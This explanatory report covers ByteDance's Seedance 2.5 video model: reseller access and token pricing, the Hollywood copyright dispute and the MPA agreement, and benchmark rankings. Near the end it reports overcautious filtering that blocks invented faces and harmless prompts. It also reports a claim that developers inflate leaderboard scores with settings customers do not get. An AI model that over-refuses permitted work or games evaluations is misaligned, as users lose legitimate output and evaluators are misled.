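| On or shortly before 10 August | Higgsfield |
| By 12 August | Runway |
| By 27 August | CometAPI |
| 28 August | APIYI |
| By mid-September | Pika |

In late July, Higgsfield, an American company that sells many video models, did not yet have Seedance 2.5 and was collecting email addresses from people who wanted it. The model's entry in Higgsfield's changelog, *What's new*, has no date, so the date given here is inferred from its position a few entries before the opening of a film festival on 10 August. Cloudflare and AdGreetz also added the model, but their notices are undated.

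Some well-known hosts were slower to offer the model. When Atlas Cloud compared the market, its own page for the model was marked "Coming Soon", WaveSpeedAI was telling customers to use version 2.0 in the meantime, and Replicate had no working page for it.

### How resale works

Seedance 2.5 is a closed model. According to Apiframe's *Seedance API*, a reseller's product card, customers can't download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), train it further or run it on their own machines. A reseller therefore sells access to ByteDance's servers:

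1. The customer sends a prompt and any reference files to the reseller.
2. The reseller converts the request into ByteDance's format and forwards it through its own account.
3. ByteDance's servers generate the video and return it with a count of the tokens used.
4. The reseller delivers the video and charges the customer at its own rate.

APIYI told customers who already used Seedance 2.0 that they only had to change the model's name in their requests to use Seedance 2.5. The name also indicates the supplier. It begins with "doubao" at Volcano Engine and "dreamina" at BytePlus, and APIYI uses the "doubao" form.

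The limits of ByteDance's API also apply to resellers. Cloudflare lists a setting for keeping the camera still, but says it has no effect because the provider doesn't support it.

Higgsfield also offers large customers Seedance models on dedicated graphics processors in the United States. It didn't specify in its announcement which versions run there or who operates the machines. ByteDance could run them itself, so the offer is not evidence that Higgsfield holds the model weights.

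### Billing by the token

ByteDance charges for tokens rather than clips or seconds. Atlas Cloud gives the official formula for estimating them:

tokens = (input video seconds + output seconds) × width × height × frames per second / 1,024

Width and height are those of the finished video. Text, images and audio don't enter the formula.

A billing token covers 1,024 pixels, the same number as each block that Seedance 1.0's encoder compressed, so the billing unit probably comes from the model's own tokens. The price rises in proportion to a clip's length, so each second costs the customer the same in a 30-second clip as in a 5-second one. The computation for full attention, however, rises with the square of the clip's length.

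凤凰网科技 reported list prices in China of 70 yuan per million tokens for requests without video input and 42 yuan for requests with it. Seedance 2.0 cost 46 and 28 yuan at 720p, so both rates rose by about half. Because the maximum clip length also doubled, the longest 720p clip cost about 45 yuan, three times as much as before.

A later price supports this reading of the formula. At 720p, one second is 21,600 tokens, or 1.51 yuan at the higher rate. In November, *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型* (杨, 2026) gave the price of a cheaper version as 0.99 yuan a second, about 34 percent less than Seedance 2.5, which implies a price of about 1.50 yuan for the full model.

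ByteDance charges a lower rate per token for requests with video input, but these requests usually use more tokens because the length of the input also counts. At these rates, a reference video longer than two thirds of the finished clip makes the request more expensive. ByteDance also sets a minimum charge for these requests, so even a short reference video can raise the price.

In BytePlus's published examples, quoted by CometAPI, a five-second 720p clip costs $1.156 without video input and $1.244 to $4.838 with it. At BytePlus's rate of $6.40 per million tokens, $1.244 corresponds to 9 seconds of video and $4.838 to 35. So the minimum charge seems to count at least 4 seconds of input, and the maximum counts the full 30. Using a 30-second white model to guide a five-second shot would cost about four times the price without video input.

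BytePlus charges only for successful generations, but a generation can succeed technically and still be useless. CometAPI calculates that if 70 of 100 five-second clips are good enough to keep, each kept clip costs $1.65 instead of $1.16.

In APIYI's tests, Seedance 2.5 produced 10-second clips when a request didn't specify a length. Seedance 2.0 had defaulted to 5 seconds, so customers who switched without changing anything else could see their bill per clip double.

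### The cost of 30 seconds in 1080p

For a 30-second widescreen clip at 1080p without video input, the formula gives:

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 / 1,024 = 1,458,000 tokens

At 70 yuan per million tokens, the clip costs about 102 yuan, or $15 at August's exchange rate. But ByteDance announced that rate before customers could choose 1080p, and it may charge more for the higher resolution. APIYI's measured prices don't settle whether it does. On 28 August, and again after a price rise, APIYI's 1080p clips cost about 11 percent more per token than its 720p clips. But on 31 August, APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 and the 2.0 family share the SeeDance2 group (0.18x)* (2026) reported the same rate for 480p, 720p and 1080p.

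Other sellers' prices abroad suggest a 1080p surcharge. CometAPI reports that BytePlus charged $10.70 per million tokens at 480p and 720p, but gives no rate for 1080p. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* lists that reseller's rates as $11.263141 at 720p and $12.315771 at 1080p. BytePlus's $10.70 is 95 percent of Segmind's 720p rate. If Segmind also keeps 5 percent at 1080p, BytePlus's 1080p rate is $11.70 and the clip costs about $17. A similar surcharge in China would raise the price there from 102 to about 112 yuan.

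The following table applies the formula to each seller's rate.

| Seller | 30 seconds at 720p | 30 seconds at 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine | 45 yuan ($6.72) | 102 yuan ($15.13), if the 70-yuan rate applies |
| BytePlus | $6.93 | $17.06, estimated from Segmind's price |
| Segmind | $7.30 | $17.96 |
| Pika | $7.28 | $13.65 until 16 September |
| APIYI, 31 August | $8.16 | $18.37 |

Actual bills are slightly higher. Segmind counts 24 frames per second plus one extra frame per clip, and APIYI's measured charge for a 30-second clip matches that count. At that length, the extra frame adds about 0.1 percent.

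Pika, an American AI video company, had the lowest price for 1080p because of a promotion with BytePlus that took 24 percent off. At 720p it charged 5 percent more than BytePlus. CometAPI charged BytePlus's list price at 720p, $0.231 a second, so any profit has to come from a discount its customers don't see.

When APIYI introduced the model on 28 August, it charged $0.90 for a five-second 720p clip, almost the same as for Seedance 2.0 and less than ByteDance's own list price. Within days it raised the price by half, to $1.35, explaining that Volcano Engine's token rate for version 2.5 was about 1.5 times the rate for 2.0 (APIYI, 2026).

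### Resolutions and missing functions

Most outside services began with 480p and 720p. Cloudflare, CometAPI and AdGreetz offered only those two resolutions, while APIYI, Pika and Segmind later added 1080p.

Higgsfield lists 480p and 720p "with upscaling up to 4K" in its changelog but advertises "native 4K" on its product page. The changelog is more credible for August because it matches ByteDance's API documentation at the time. Software that upscales a 720p frame to 4K has to fill in most of the pixels, so small faces or lettering may not gain real detail.

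The services also differed in what customers could do with the model. Cloudflare offered nearly the full set of features: references, first and last frames, editing, extension and automatic length. CometAPI listed only text-to-video and image-to-video, without the large sets of references or the editing that ByteDance advertised. AdGreetz split the model into two products, one for text and starting images and one for references.

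According to APIYI, ByteDance's own system rejects a request that specifies an aspect ratio if the clip has to take its ratio from a first frame or an existing video. The system encodes 1080p files in H.265 and lower-resolution files in H.264, which older editing software is more likely to open.

### Access in the United States and content filters

Americans could use Seedance 2.0 in the paid version of CapCut. For version 2.5, the clearest evidence of American access in August comes from outside sellers. Higgsfield's largest market is the United States, and its changelog entry for the model lists no regional limit. Runway and Pika are also American companies.

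Higgsfield later added Draft Mode, a cheaper way to preview clips with Seedance 2.5, but excluded the United States, "where the provider doesn't offer the model". "The model" here seems to mean only Draft Mode, since Higgsfield did not withdraw the ordinary version of Seedance 2.5 there.

ByteDance's face and deepfake checks also apply to customers of outside services such as Cloudflare, so changing resellers is unlikely to get a blocked photograph through. A reseller can add stricter rules, and ByteDance's terms still govern commercial use of the videos, according to Apiframe.

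Users can also use the prompt to tell the model what to leave out. A sample prompt about a dancing couple in Higgsfield's guide to the model excludes brands, logos, readable text and recognisable songs. Nothing guarantees that the model will follow such an instruction.

### Higgsfield, an American seller of Chinese models

Higgsfield first tried to build its own video model to compete with OpenAI's Sora. 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* describes how its founders, the former Snap executive Alex Mashrabov and the engineer Yerzat Dulat, then switched to selling other companies' models. Mashrabov reasoned that new models appeared almost every week and no laboratory would be the best at everything, so depending on one would be a mistake.

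Dina (2026), in *Higgsfield Series B*, reported in August that Higgsfield had raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, about four times its value in January. Its annualised revenue had grown from $20 million to $700 million in a year. According to 凤凰网's *AI视频生成平台Higgsfield从高盛、英特尔等处融资4亿美元，估值达54亿美元* (2026), most of that revenue came from businesses, which had contributed less than a quarter in January.

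钛媒体 attributes much of this rise to Chinese video models and calls Seedance the most prominent one on Higgsfield, which also sold Kling, MiniMax's H3 and Alibaba's models. But Seedance can't account for all of the growth, because by 钛媒体's figures Higgsfield already had annualised revenue of $230 million in January, a month before Seedance 2.0 appeared.

Customers who could go to ByteDance directly might choose Higgsfield because one subscription covers more than 50 image, video and audio models, so they can send the same prompt to several and keep the best result. Higgsfield also adds menus for the decade, lighting, lens and mood of a shot. Cloudflare's list of inputs for ByteDance's model includes no such settings, so Higgsfield may just add the user's choices to the prompt as text.

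Stored projects and shared workspaces are harder for a competitor to copy. An advertising team that keeps its characters, products and unfinished scenes on Higgsfield would have to move all of them to switch. 钛媒体 cites the research firm Sacra's estimate that about 40 percent of use is already through tools such as Cinema Studio and Marketing Studio instead of the models alone.

Higgsfield's entry price is also low. Its cheapest plan is listed at $9 a month, compared with $15 at Runway and $19 at Dreamina, although these fees are a poor guide to cost because the plans include different amounts of video. 钛媒体 says that Higgsfield sells the models close to cost and makes its money on the tools around them, but its prices for individual clips don't quite fit this. In November, Higgsfield priced a 10-second 720p clip at $3.43, while Volcano Engine charged about 15 yuan ($2.22) for the same clip.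 Customers without an unlimited plan were therefore paying a markup of more than half.

ByteDance gains a sales channel in return. Customers outside China made about half of all calls to Seedance 2.0 by the end of June, up from a third, according to 钛媒体. Higgsfield also showcased the model by using it to make *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film that it showed at the Cannes film market. BytePlus gave Higgsfield exclusive access to Seedance 2.0 Mini, a smaller model.

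The arrangement leaves Higgsfield dependent on a supplier that also competes with it, since ByteDance sells the same model to the same users through Dreamina. Higgsfield was advertising a week of unlimited Seedance 2.5 before it could offer the model. By early October, it had logged four problems on the supplier's side in its changelog, which made Seedance 2.5 or its Draft Mode slow or caused generations to fail. Higgsfield usually refunded the credits, though a refund is little help to an agency with a deadline, and it could not fix the service itself.

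Its best protection is the choice of other models. By late October, Higgsfield also offered Kling 4.0 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, both of which can make 30-second clips. A customer with a simple prompt could switch to either within minutes. A project built on 50 references would be harder to move, because Kling 4.0 accepts only 15. Kling also had failures on the supplier's side.

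## Hollywood's copyright complaint and the August 2026 agreement

ByteDance's strict checks on faces and characters largely date from a dispute over Seedance 2.0. In February 2026, the model's clips of film stars and studio characters spread on social media, and Hollywood accused ByteDance of using its work without permission. ByteDance promised better safeguards and delayed the model's release abroad. On 17 August, it signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the large Hollywood studios, but neither side has published the text.

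### The Cruise and Pitt clip

On 11 February, the Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted an AI-generated video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Robinson wrote that he had used a two-line prompt, in a post reproduced in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the Deadpool films, responded that "it's likely over for us", according to TechSpot.

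Other users posted clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, as Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported. Some clips drew millions of views, according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). ByteDance then offered the model only in China, but the videos reached viewers worldwide.

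MPA chairman Charles Rivkin objected almost at once, accusing Seedance of "unauthorised use of US copyrighted works on a massive scale" within a single day (Mann, 2026, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*). He said the service had no meaningful safeguards and called on ByteDance to stop.

The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported the studios on 13 February. It also objected to the use of its members' voices and faces, which it said "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood", according to NDTV's *We've Heard Concerns*.

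Disney was the first studio to send a cease-and-desist letter, accusing ByteDance of "hijacking" its characters and citing clips based on Marvel and Star Wars. Paramount Skydance followed with a letter alleging "blatant infringement". Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures had also sent letters by 20 February.

ByteDance replied in a statement to the BBC, quoted by Screen Daily, that it respected intellectual property rights and had heard the concerns. It said it was strengthening its "current safeguards" to prevent the unauthorised use of "intellectual property and likeness by users".

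ByteDance attributed the misuse of its tool to users and said it would make such misuse harder, but the studios considered ByteDance itself the infringer.

### The MPA's letter of 20 February

The MPA then sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. It wrote to ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". Axios obtained a copy of the letter (*Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026). The MPA included examples of clips based on its members' films and said its investigators were still finding new ones on social media a week after the launch.

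The MPA also rejected ByteDance's promise of safeguards as too vague. It wanted "far more than general statements" and asked ByteDance to confirm in writing by 27 February which steps it had taken. Neither side seems to have published an answer. In March, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) observed that ByteDance still hadn't explained what it would change.

The MPA's most serious charge was that infringement was a "feature, not a bug" of Seedance, a phrase Davies quotes in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. ByteDance could fix an unexpected weakness that a few users had found, and apologise for it. But if the ability to produce famous characters was part of the product's appeal, the company would have profited from the copying and would find it harder to blame users.

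The public evidence doesn't fully support either account. ByteDance already restricted the use of real people's portraits, so it had foreseen part of the problem. But the number of clips with famous characters in the first week suggests that any safeguards it had against them were weak.

VideoAge International reported that the letter also covered Seedream 5.0 Lite, ByteDance's image generator. A studio objects to a still picture of Spider-Man for much the same reasons as a video, and a user can turn the picture into a video.

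### Copying films to train the model

The dispute raises three legal questions, and a company could win on one and lose on another. The first concerns training, because engineers have to copy a very large number of videos to train a video generator, and copyright gives a film's owner control over copying. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* reports that the MPA accused ByteDance of training on studio content without permission.

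In the United States, AI companies usually defend training as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without a licence. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the company copied and the effect on the market for the original. A developer can argue that the model learns general patterns of movement and light and doesn't store films. A studio can answer that the developer copied whole films and that the model competes with the people who made them.

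ByteDance did not argue fair use or describe the training data in its February statement. The "public" repositories it had mentioned for Seedance 1.0 may be public only in the sense that anyone could watch the videos online, which doesn't make them free to copy.

The clips are some evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on the studios' films. A model that draws Darth Vader from his name alone must have been trained on images of him, but those could have come from trailers, posters, toys or fan videos as well as the films. The studios would need ByteDance's training records to establish the source.

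American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad. ByteDance's Seed team has labs in the United States and other countries, and the company hasn't said where it collected the videos or trained the model.

### Characters in the finished clip

The second question is whether a generated clip infringes copyright, regardless of how the developer trained the model. Copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as the films it appears in, so a new scene with Spider-Man can infringe even if no frame matches an existing film. Copyright doesn't protect general ideas. Anyone may make a video about a masked hero who climbs buildings, but giving him Spider-Man's costume and web pattern may infringe. In line with this distinction, the MPA accused ByteDance of producing content that "closely replicates distinctive characters".

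A video model could reproduce a Marvel character from a user's reference images even if it had never been trained on a Marvel film. Atlas Cloud (2026), a reseller, calls Seedance 2.0 "a copying machine if the reference is Iron Man", because users could supply up to nine images and get a video of the same character. Seedance 2.5 accepts 30 images, which helps advertisers keep a product consistent but could also let users reproduce a studio's character more accurately.

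A court would also have to decide who made the copy. The user chooses the character and writes the prompt, while ByteDance generates the video on its servers and collects the fee. A company can be liable for its own copying and, under some conditions, for helping others copy.

### An actor's face and voice

Copyright doesn't protect a person's face. In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity, a set of mostly state laws that let people control the commercial use of their name, appearance and often their voice. The rules vary by state, and the right normally belongs to the actor, not the studio that made the film.

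The rooftop fight mainly raises a likeness claim, because the point of the clip was that the two men looked like Cruise and Pitt, while a clip of Darth Vader in his mask mainly raises a copyright claim. If a user puts a recognisable actor in the costume of a Marvel hero he once played, both the actor and the studio may object, and permission from one doesn't settle the other's claim.

SAG-AFTRA's statement did more than endorse the studios' letters. The union also said ByteDance had ignored the basic principle of consent. A studio could in theory license a character to an AI company for a fee, but the actor who played the part might still refuse consent.

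### The delayed release abroad

In February, ByteDance said Seedance 2.0 would soon reach CapCut users around the world. By mid-March, it had postponed the international release, according to ChatAI's *ByteDance Postpones Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 After Hollywood Backlash* (2026).

Despite the delay, two members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Peter Welch, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, on 17 March. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026) presents the model as a threat to American intellectual property and creative workers' livelihoods. The senators called ByteDance's pledges a "delay tactic" and told the company to shut the model down, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down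 ‘Seedance 2.0’*. The letter was not legally binding, and ByteDance did not comply.

Two weeks later, ByteDance began a cautious release abroad with watermarks and new intellectual property safeguards, described in The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). The model reached the United States on 7 April, according to Atlas Cloud, almost eight weeks after its official launch.

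That left ByteDance little time to rebuild a large video model from different data, so it probably added most of the new protection around the existing model, by checking users' inputs and the model's outputs. If so, the model may still have been able to generate Darth Vader even though the service blocked such videos.

### Safeguards on faces and characters

ByteDance has disclosed only parts of its system. Besides blocking real faces and copyrighted characters in CapCut, it put an invisible watermark in the videos, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

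A block prevents a clip from being made, whereas a watermark can only help establish afterwards which model made a clip. The MPA had based part of its complaint on videos "publicly attributed to Seedance", which meant relying on what people wrote when they posted them. A reliable watermark would give a studio better evidence than a caption if the studio or the platform can read it, but ByteDance's public descriptions don't make clear who can.

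Faces and characters also need different checks. Software can detect a character such as Iron Man by comparing an image with known pictures of him, but checking a face would require determining whether the person exists and has agreed to appear. Detecting a realistic face is much easier than establishing either fact, so a cautious company may block all realistic faces and make exceptions for verified users.

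ByteDance seems to have done roughly this with Seedance 2.0. WaveSpeedAI complained that the model rejected every realistic human face as a reference, including AI-generated characters who had never appeared anywhere else. WaveSpeedAI had a reason to make the filters sound bad, since the same article promoted alternatives to Seedance. Still, a filter that blocks invented characters along with real people makes the model much less useful for drama, because a filmmaker needs to supply a character's face for every clip to keep it consistent.

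ByteDance kept the face screening for version 2.5. The filter may block users who upload photographs of themselves, even though Dreamina bans only unauthorised likenesses, and some clips that break that ban can still pass the filter.

### The August finding on refusals

In August, the film trade publication Deadline reported research on whether Seedance 2.5 still produced such clips. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a summary of Deadline's exclusive, says the model was "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The summary does not name the researchers or give the number of prompts or the share the model refused.

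Without those numbers, the finding shows only that Seedance 2.5 blocked the kind of request that caused the February scandal in the researchers' tests, not how often its safeguards fail. If a tester tries 20 prompts and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 300 refusals out of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. Even a 1 percent failure rate could produce many clips on a popular service, since 100,000 such requests would yield 1,000 videos.

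The choice of prompts matters as much as their number, because a test of only the most famous American characters would show little about Japanese anime or lesser-known actors. Results could also differ between ByteDance's own apps and the API, or between China and the United States, if the company applies different rules in each.

A model can also easily achieve a high refusal rate by refusing too much. A useful test would count how often the model rejects harmless requests, such as those for an original superhero or an unknown actor who has given consent. Jimeng's rejection of 钛媒体's prompt for a railway-station farewell may have been unrelated to copyright, but it shows that the service could block innocent prompts.

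Statements from ByteDance and the MPA are consistent with the research. ByteDance said that newer versions of its models had stronger protections, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). The MPA said that ByteDance had taken its feedback and added new safeguards, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The MPA's statement is stronger evidence because six months earlier it had called ByteDance's promises inadequate. But the MPA had just negotiated an agreement with ByteDance and had an interest in presenting the talks as a success.

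### The memorandum of 17 August

The talks began after the February letter and lasted several months. ByteDance and the MPA announced the resulting memorandum of understanding 17 days after the launch of Seedance 2.5. PetaPixel notes that the announcement also followed the release of the image model Seedream 5.0 Pro, and that ByteDance had reportedly put the protections into both new models. The memorandum therefore seems to confirm existing safeguards and include a promise to continue the work.

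Rivkin's statement fits this order of events because he credited the preceding months of talks with "meaningful guardrails on Seedance and Seedream" and said the two sides would "further fortify" them. Rogovin, for ByteDance, said that responsible innovation and protection for rights holders belonged together. In the Chinese text published by DoNews, he added that cooperation would deepen as the technology developed across ByteDance's products.

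The published statements leave most of the practical terms open.

| Subject | What the two sides have made public |
|---|---|
| Models | Generative video and image models "like Seedance and Seedream" |
| Services | TikTok, its US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others" |
| Safeguards | A shared framework to maintain strong safeguards, with no technical description |
| Cooperation | A commitment to continue as the technology develops |
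| Testing and penalties | No terms |
| Training data | No terms |
| Payment or damages | No terms |
| Actors' faces and voices | No terms |

The wording on models and services comes from Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) reports the commitment to cooperate.

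The phrase "among others" makes it unclear which services the agreement covers. The list doesn't name Jimeng, Doubao or the cloud businesses that sell the model to companies such as Higgsfield. ByteDance can apply the same checks on its own servers to requests from any service, but the public wording doesn't show that it promised to.

Some early coverage made the agreement sound more definite than this. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *TikTok owner ByteDance signs Motion Picture Association deal* that the agreement will ensure more safeguards in ByteDance's AI tools. Knapp (2026) describes it in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* as a framework for how the models "can pull from" existing films and series. That wording could suggest a licence, but Knapp adds that the two sides had not shared specific details. The Next Web calls the agreement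 a voluntary pact and "a truce, not a settlement".

Memoranda of understanding often record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties, although this depends on the wording. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the MPA could do anything about a weaker filter except complain again. If ByteDance loosened a filter because it blocked too many harmless clips, only ByteDance and the MPA would know whether that broke a promise.

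World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* calls the agreement the first of its kind, and IIPLA describes it as the MPA's first formal agreement with an AI company. The studios quickly got protection against the clips that had alarmed them most. ByteDance could keep selling the model, whose users include advertisers and film companies with good reasons to avoid a copyright dispute.

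### Training data, actors and the possibility of a lawsuit

As The Next Web points out, the memorandum addresses the complaint about characters in finished clips far better than the complaint about training. A filter can stop Seedance from showing Iron Man, but it doesn't undo any copying done to train the model. The announcement also doesn't commit ByteDance to disclose its training data, remove studio films from it or train future models without them.

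The studios also don't appear to receive any money. The MPA's announcement includes no licensing arrangement like the one ByteDance has with Stephen Chow for remakes of his films. A studio that wants to sell such a licence would presumably have to negotiate it separately.

Actors have even less certainty. SAG-AFTRA is not a party to the agreement, and the public statements refer to copyright, intellectual property and creative content, but not to likeness. ByteDance's February pledge did cover likeness, and its face checks may protect actors in practice. But a promise to a studio group gives an actor no obvious way to demand that ByteDance remove a clip or pay for it. The reports by The Next Web and Business Standard include no union response to the agreement.

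The agreement with the MPA, Hollywood's trade group, doesn't resolve the concerns of rights holders outside the group. According to The Next Web, Japan opened a separate inquiry into videos that resembled anime characters, and the agreement doesn't resolve that inquiry either.

No studio had sued over Seedance 2.0 by 16 July, according to Atlas Cloud, and none seems to have sued over either version by early December. The Next Web suggests that the studios preferred to negotiate because ByteDance is based where American courts cannot easily reach it. That can only be part of the reason, since ByteDance offers CapCut and Dreamina to Americans and has that business to protect. A lawsuit would also have been slow, and the studios wanted the clips to stop at once.

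Because the studios negotiated instead of suing in the United States, they could not ask a court to make ByteDance hand over records of its training data, which may be the only way to find out whether it used their films. American law generally allows three years to bring a copyright claim, so a studio could still sue over the February 2026 clips until early 2029, unless it gave up that right in an agreement with ByteDance.

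## Tests and rankings against rival models

In blind votes on short clips, Seedance 2.5 tied with several rivals that cost much less, and its score was barely higher than Seedance 2.0's. Reviewers who gave it more complicated tasks found that it followed camera instructions well but sometimes failed to keep the scene consistent.

### The October ranking for image-to-video

On 26 October 2026, these seven models led the ranking for image-to-video with sound from Artificial Analysis:

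| Model | Developer | Score | 95% interval | Samples | Listed price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | MiniMax | 1140 | 1124 to 1156 | 4,209 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | Black Forest Labs | 1138 | 1123 to 1153 | 5,054 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1138 | 1121 to 1155 | 3,688 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | 1132 | 1115 to 1149 | 3,368 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1127 | 1111 to 1143 | 5,144 | $12.00 |
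| MiniMax H3 Max | fal, from MiniMax's H3 | 1125 | 1108 to 1142 | 3,476 | $5.76 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1121 | 1103 to 1139 | 2,799 | $22.45 |

Seedance 2.5 was 17 points ahead of its predecessor. The Elo formula turns this into an expected win rate:

1 / (1 + 10^(−17/400)) ≈ 0.52

With a 17-point lead, evaluators should prefer Seedance 2.5's clip to Seedance 2.0's in about 52 of 100 pairings, but the lead is uncertain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is the square root of 17² + 18², or about 25 points. The true difference could therefore range from 8 points in favour of Seedance 2.0 to 42 in favour of 2.5, which corresponds to a win rate of 49 to 56 percent for 2.5. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Artificial Analysis would need about twice as many votes to confirm a 17-point lead.

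Seedance 2.5 scores close to its leading rivals, with two points separating it from MiniMax H3 and 11 from Wan 3.0. Artificial Analysis therefore gives it a range of possible ranks from first to seventh.

The ranking does separate these seven models from older ones. Seedance 2.5 led Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.1 by 77 points and Google's Veo 3.1 by 110, so it should win about 61 of 100 pairings against HappyHorse-1.1 and 65 of 100 against Veo 3.1. ByteDance had one of the best models for this task in October, but it had lost the clear lead that Seedance 2.0 held over Veo and Kling in the spring.

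### Thirteen times the price of FLUX

Seedance 2.5 had the highest listed price of any model in the ranking. At $34.12 a minute, it cost about 1.5 times as much as Seedance 2.0, seven times as much as H3 and 13 times as much as FLUX 3 Max. This price supports the earlier estimate of $17.06 for a 30-second 1080p clip from BytePlus, which is exactly half as much.

The price gap with FLUX and H3 is probably smaller than it looks. According to Artificial Analysis, the listed prices are for one minute of 1080p video on the developer's own API at default settings. But evaluators saw FLUX 3 Max at 720p and H3 at 768p, and some of the prices may be for those lower resolutions. The ordinary FLUX 3 is listed at $17.40, and it would be strange for the Max version to cost a seventh as much at the same resolution.

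Another reason for doubt is that on 24 August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* carried the same note about 1080p but listed "Seedance 2.0 720p" at $9.07 a minute. ByteDance's token formula gives exactly that price for 720p video at $7 per million tokens. The $22.45 listed in October fits 1080p video at $7.70 per million. The listed price therefore rose mainly because the resolution changed.

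A fairer comparison uses BytePlus's August rate for Seedance 2.5 at 720p, or about $13.90 a minute. That is still more than five times the listed price of FLUX 3 Max and almost three times that of H3. For the price of one Seedance clip, a user could generate five FLUX clips of the same length and choose the best. Seedance would be better value only if its clips needed far fewer retries or the task required features that FLUX lacks.

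Wan 3.0 may be the more serious competitor for long clips because it also generates 30 seconds at once. Its listed price was about a third of Seedance 2.5's, or slightly less than Seedance's 720p price.

### Why scores from different months don't match

Seedance 2.0's score fell from 1191 points in August to 1121 in October because Artificial Analysis changed the reference model, not because Seedance 2.0 had become worse. In August, Artificial Analysis set Seedance 1.5 pro at 1000 points and scored all other models relative to it. In October, it used Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) as the reference.

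The scale changed between August and October, but Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 stayed almost the same, at 119 points in August and 121 in October. Because of the new scale, comparing Seedance 2.5's 1138 in October with Seedance 2.0's 1191 in August would make the new model wrongly appear much worse.

The voters may have changed as well. The August page describes "blind user votes", while the October ranking with sound uses only votes from evaluators Artificial Analysis had vetted. H3 was 7 points behind Seedance 2.0 in August and 19 ahead in October, but both differences are within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis has announced another version of the ranking with new prompts, which will make comparisons over time even harder.

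### Text-to-video votes and newer rivals

Scores for text-to-video are harder to find. Seedance 2.5 was not in an August table of blind votes on videos with sound, published by invideo, a company that sells video tools. Google's Gemini Omni Flash led that table with 1245 points, followed by MiniMax H3 with 1242 and Seedance 2.0 with 1225. The top three were also close here, since a 20-point lead corresponds to a 53 percent win rate for Gemini Omni Flash over Seedance 2.0.

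According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the voting site added the 720p version of Seedance 2.5 to its text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing rankings on 17 August. H3 had joined the first two rankings two weeks earlier, and Wan 3.0 followed in early September.

By 1 December, newer models led Arena's image-to-video ranking, which covered 51 models and about 2.7 million votes. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was first with 1510 points, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1498 and H3 with 1495 (Arena, 2026). Seedance 2.5 was outside the top three but may not have been far behind, since only 15 points separated first from third. Arena had added it at 720p rather than at the higher resolutions that ByteDance offered later.

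H3 came out on the same day as Seedance 2.5. Anyone can download H3's weights, so users who want the best results on short image-to-video clips no longer need a closed model.

High scores can also come from settings that ordinary customers don't get. *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (黄 and 樊, 2026) quotes an unnamed person close to the industry who said that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 topped Artificial Analysis' rankings with a very large number of denoising steps. The person gave the example of 32 steps in the public API and perhaps 1,024 in the ranked version, which would take about 32 times as much computation per clip.

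This claim comes from one anonymous source, and its figures were only an illustration. But the incentive exists, because a developer can afford to spend far more per clip on a few thousand tests than on millions of customer requests. Users should therefore test a model through the API they intend to buy.

### H3, Wan, Kling, Gemini and FLUX

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released H3 on 31 July. In mid-July it had not yet decided to release the weights, according to 黄 and 樊, but potential customers told its sales staff that another closed model would struggle against Seedance. MiniMax published a base version and held back some parts, including the component that processes complicated reference material and the one that regenerates clips at 2K. Reviewers have tested H3 with 15-second clips, half of Seedance 2.5's maximum length.

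Other companies can modify H3 because its weights are open. On 27 August, fal released H3 Max, which generates a 5-second clip at 768p in less than 3 seconds. That is fast enough to stream video live, and one developer used the model to build Infinite Slop, a live AI video site that had 37,000 viewers on its first day. H3 Max scored 15 points below H3 in October, but the difference is too small to show that the extra speed reduced quality.

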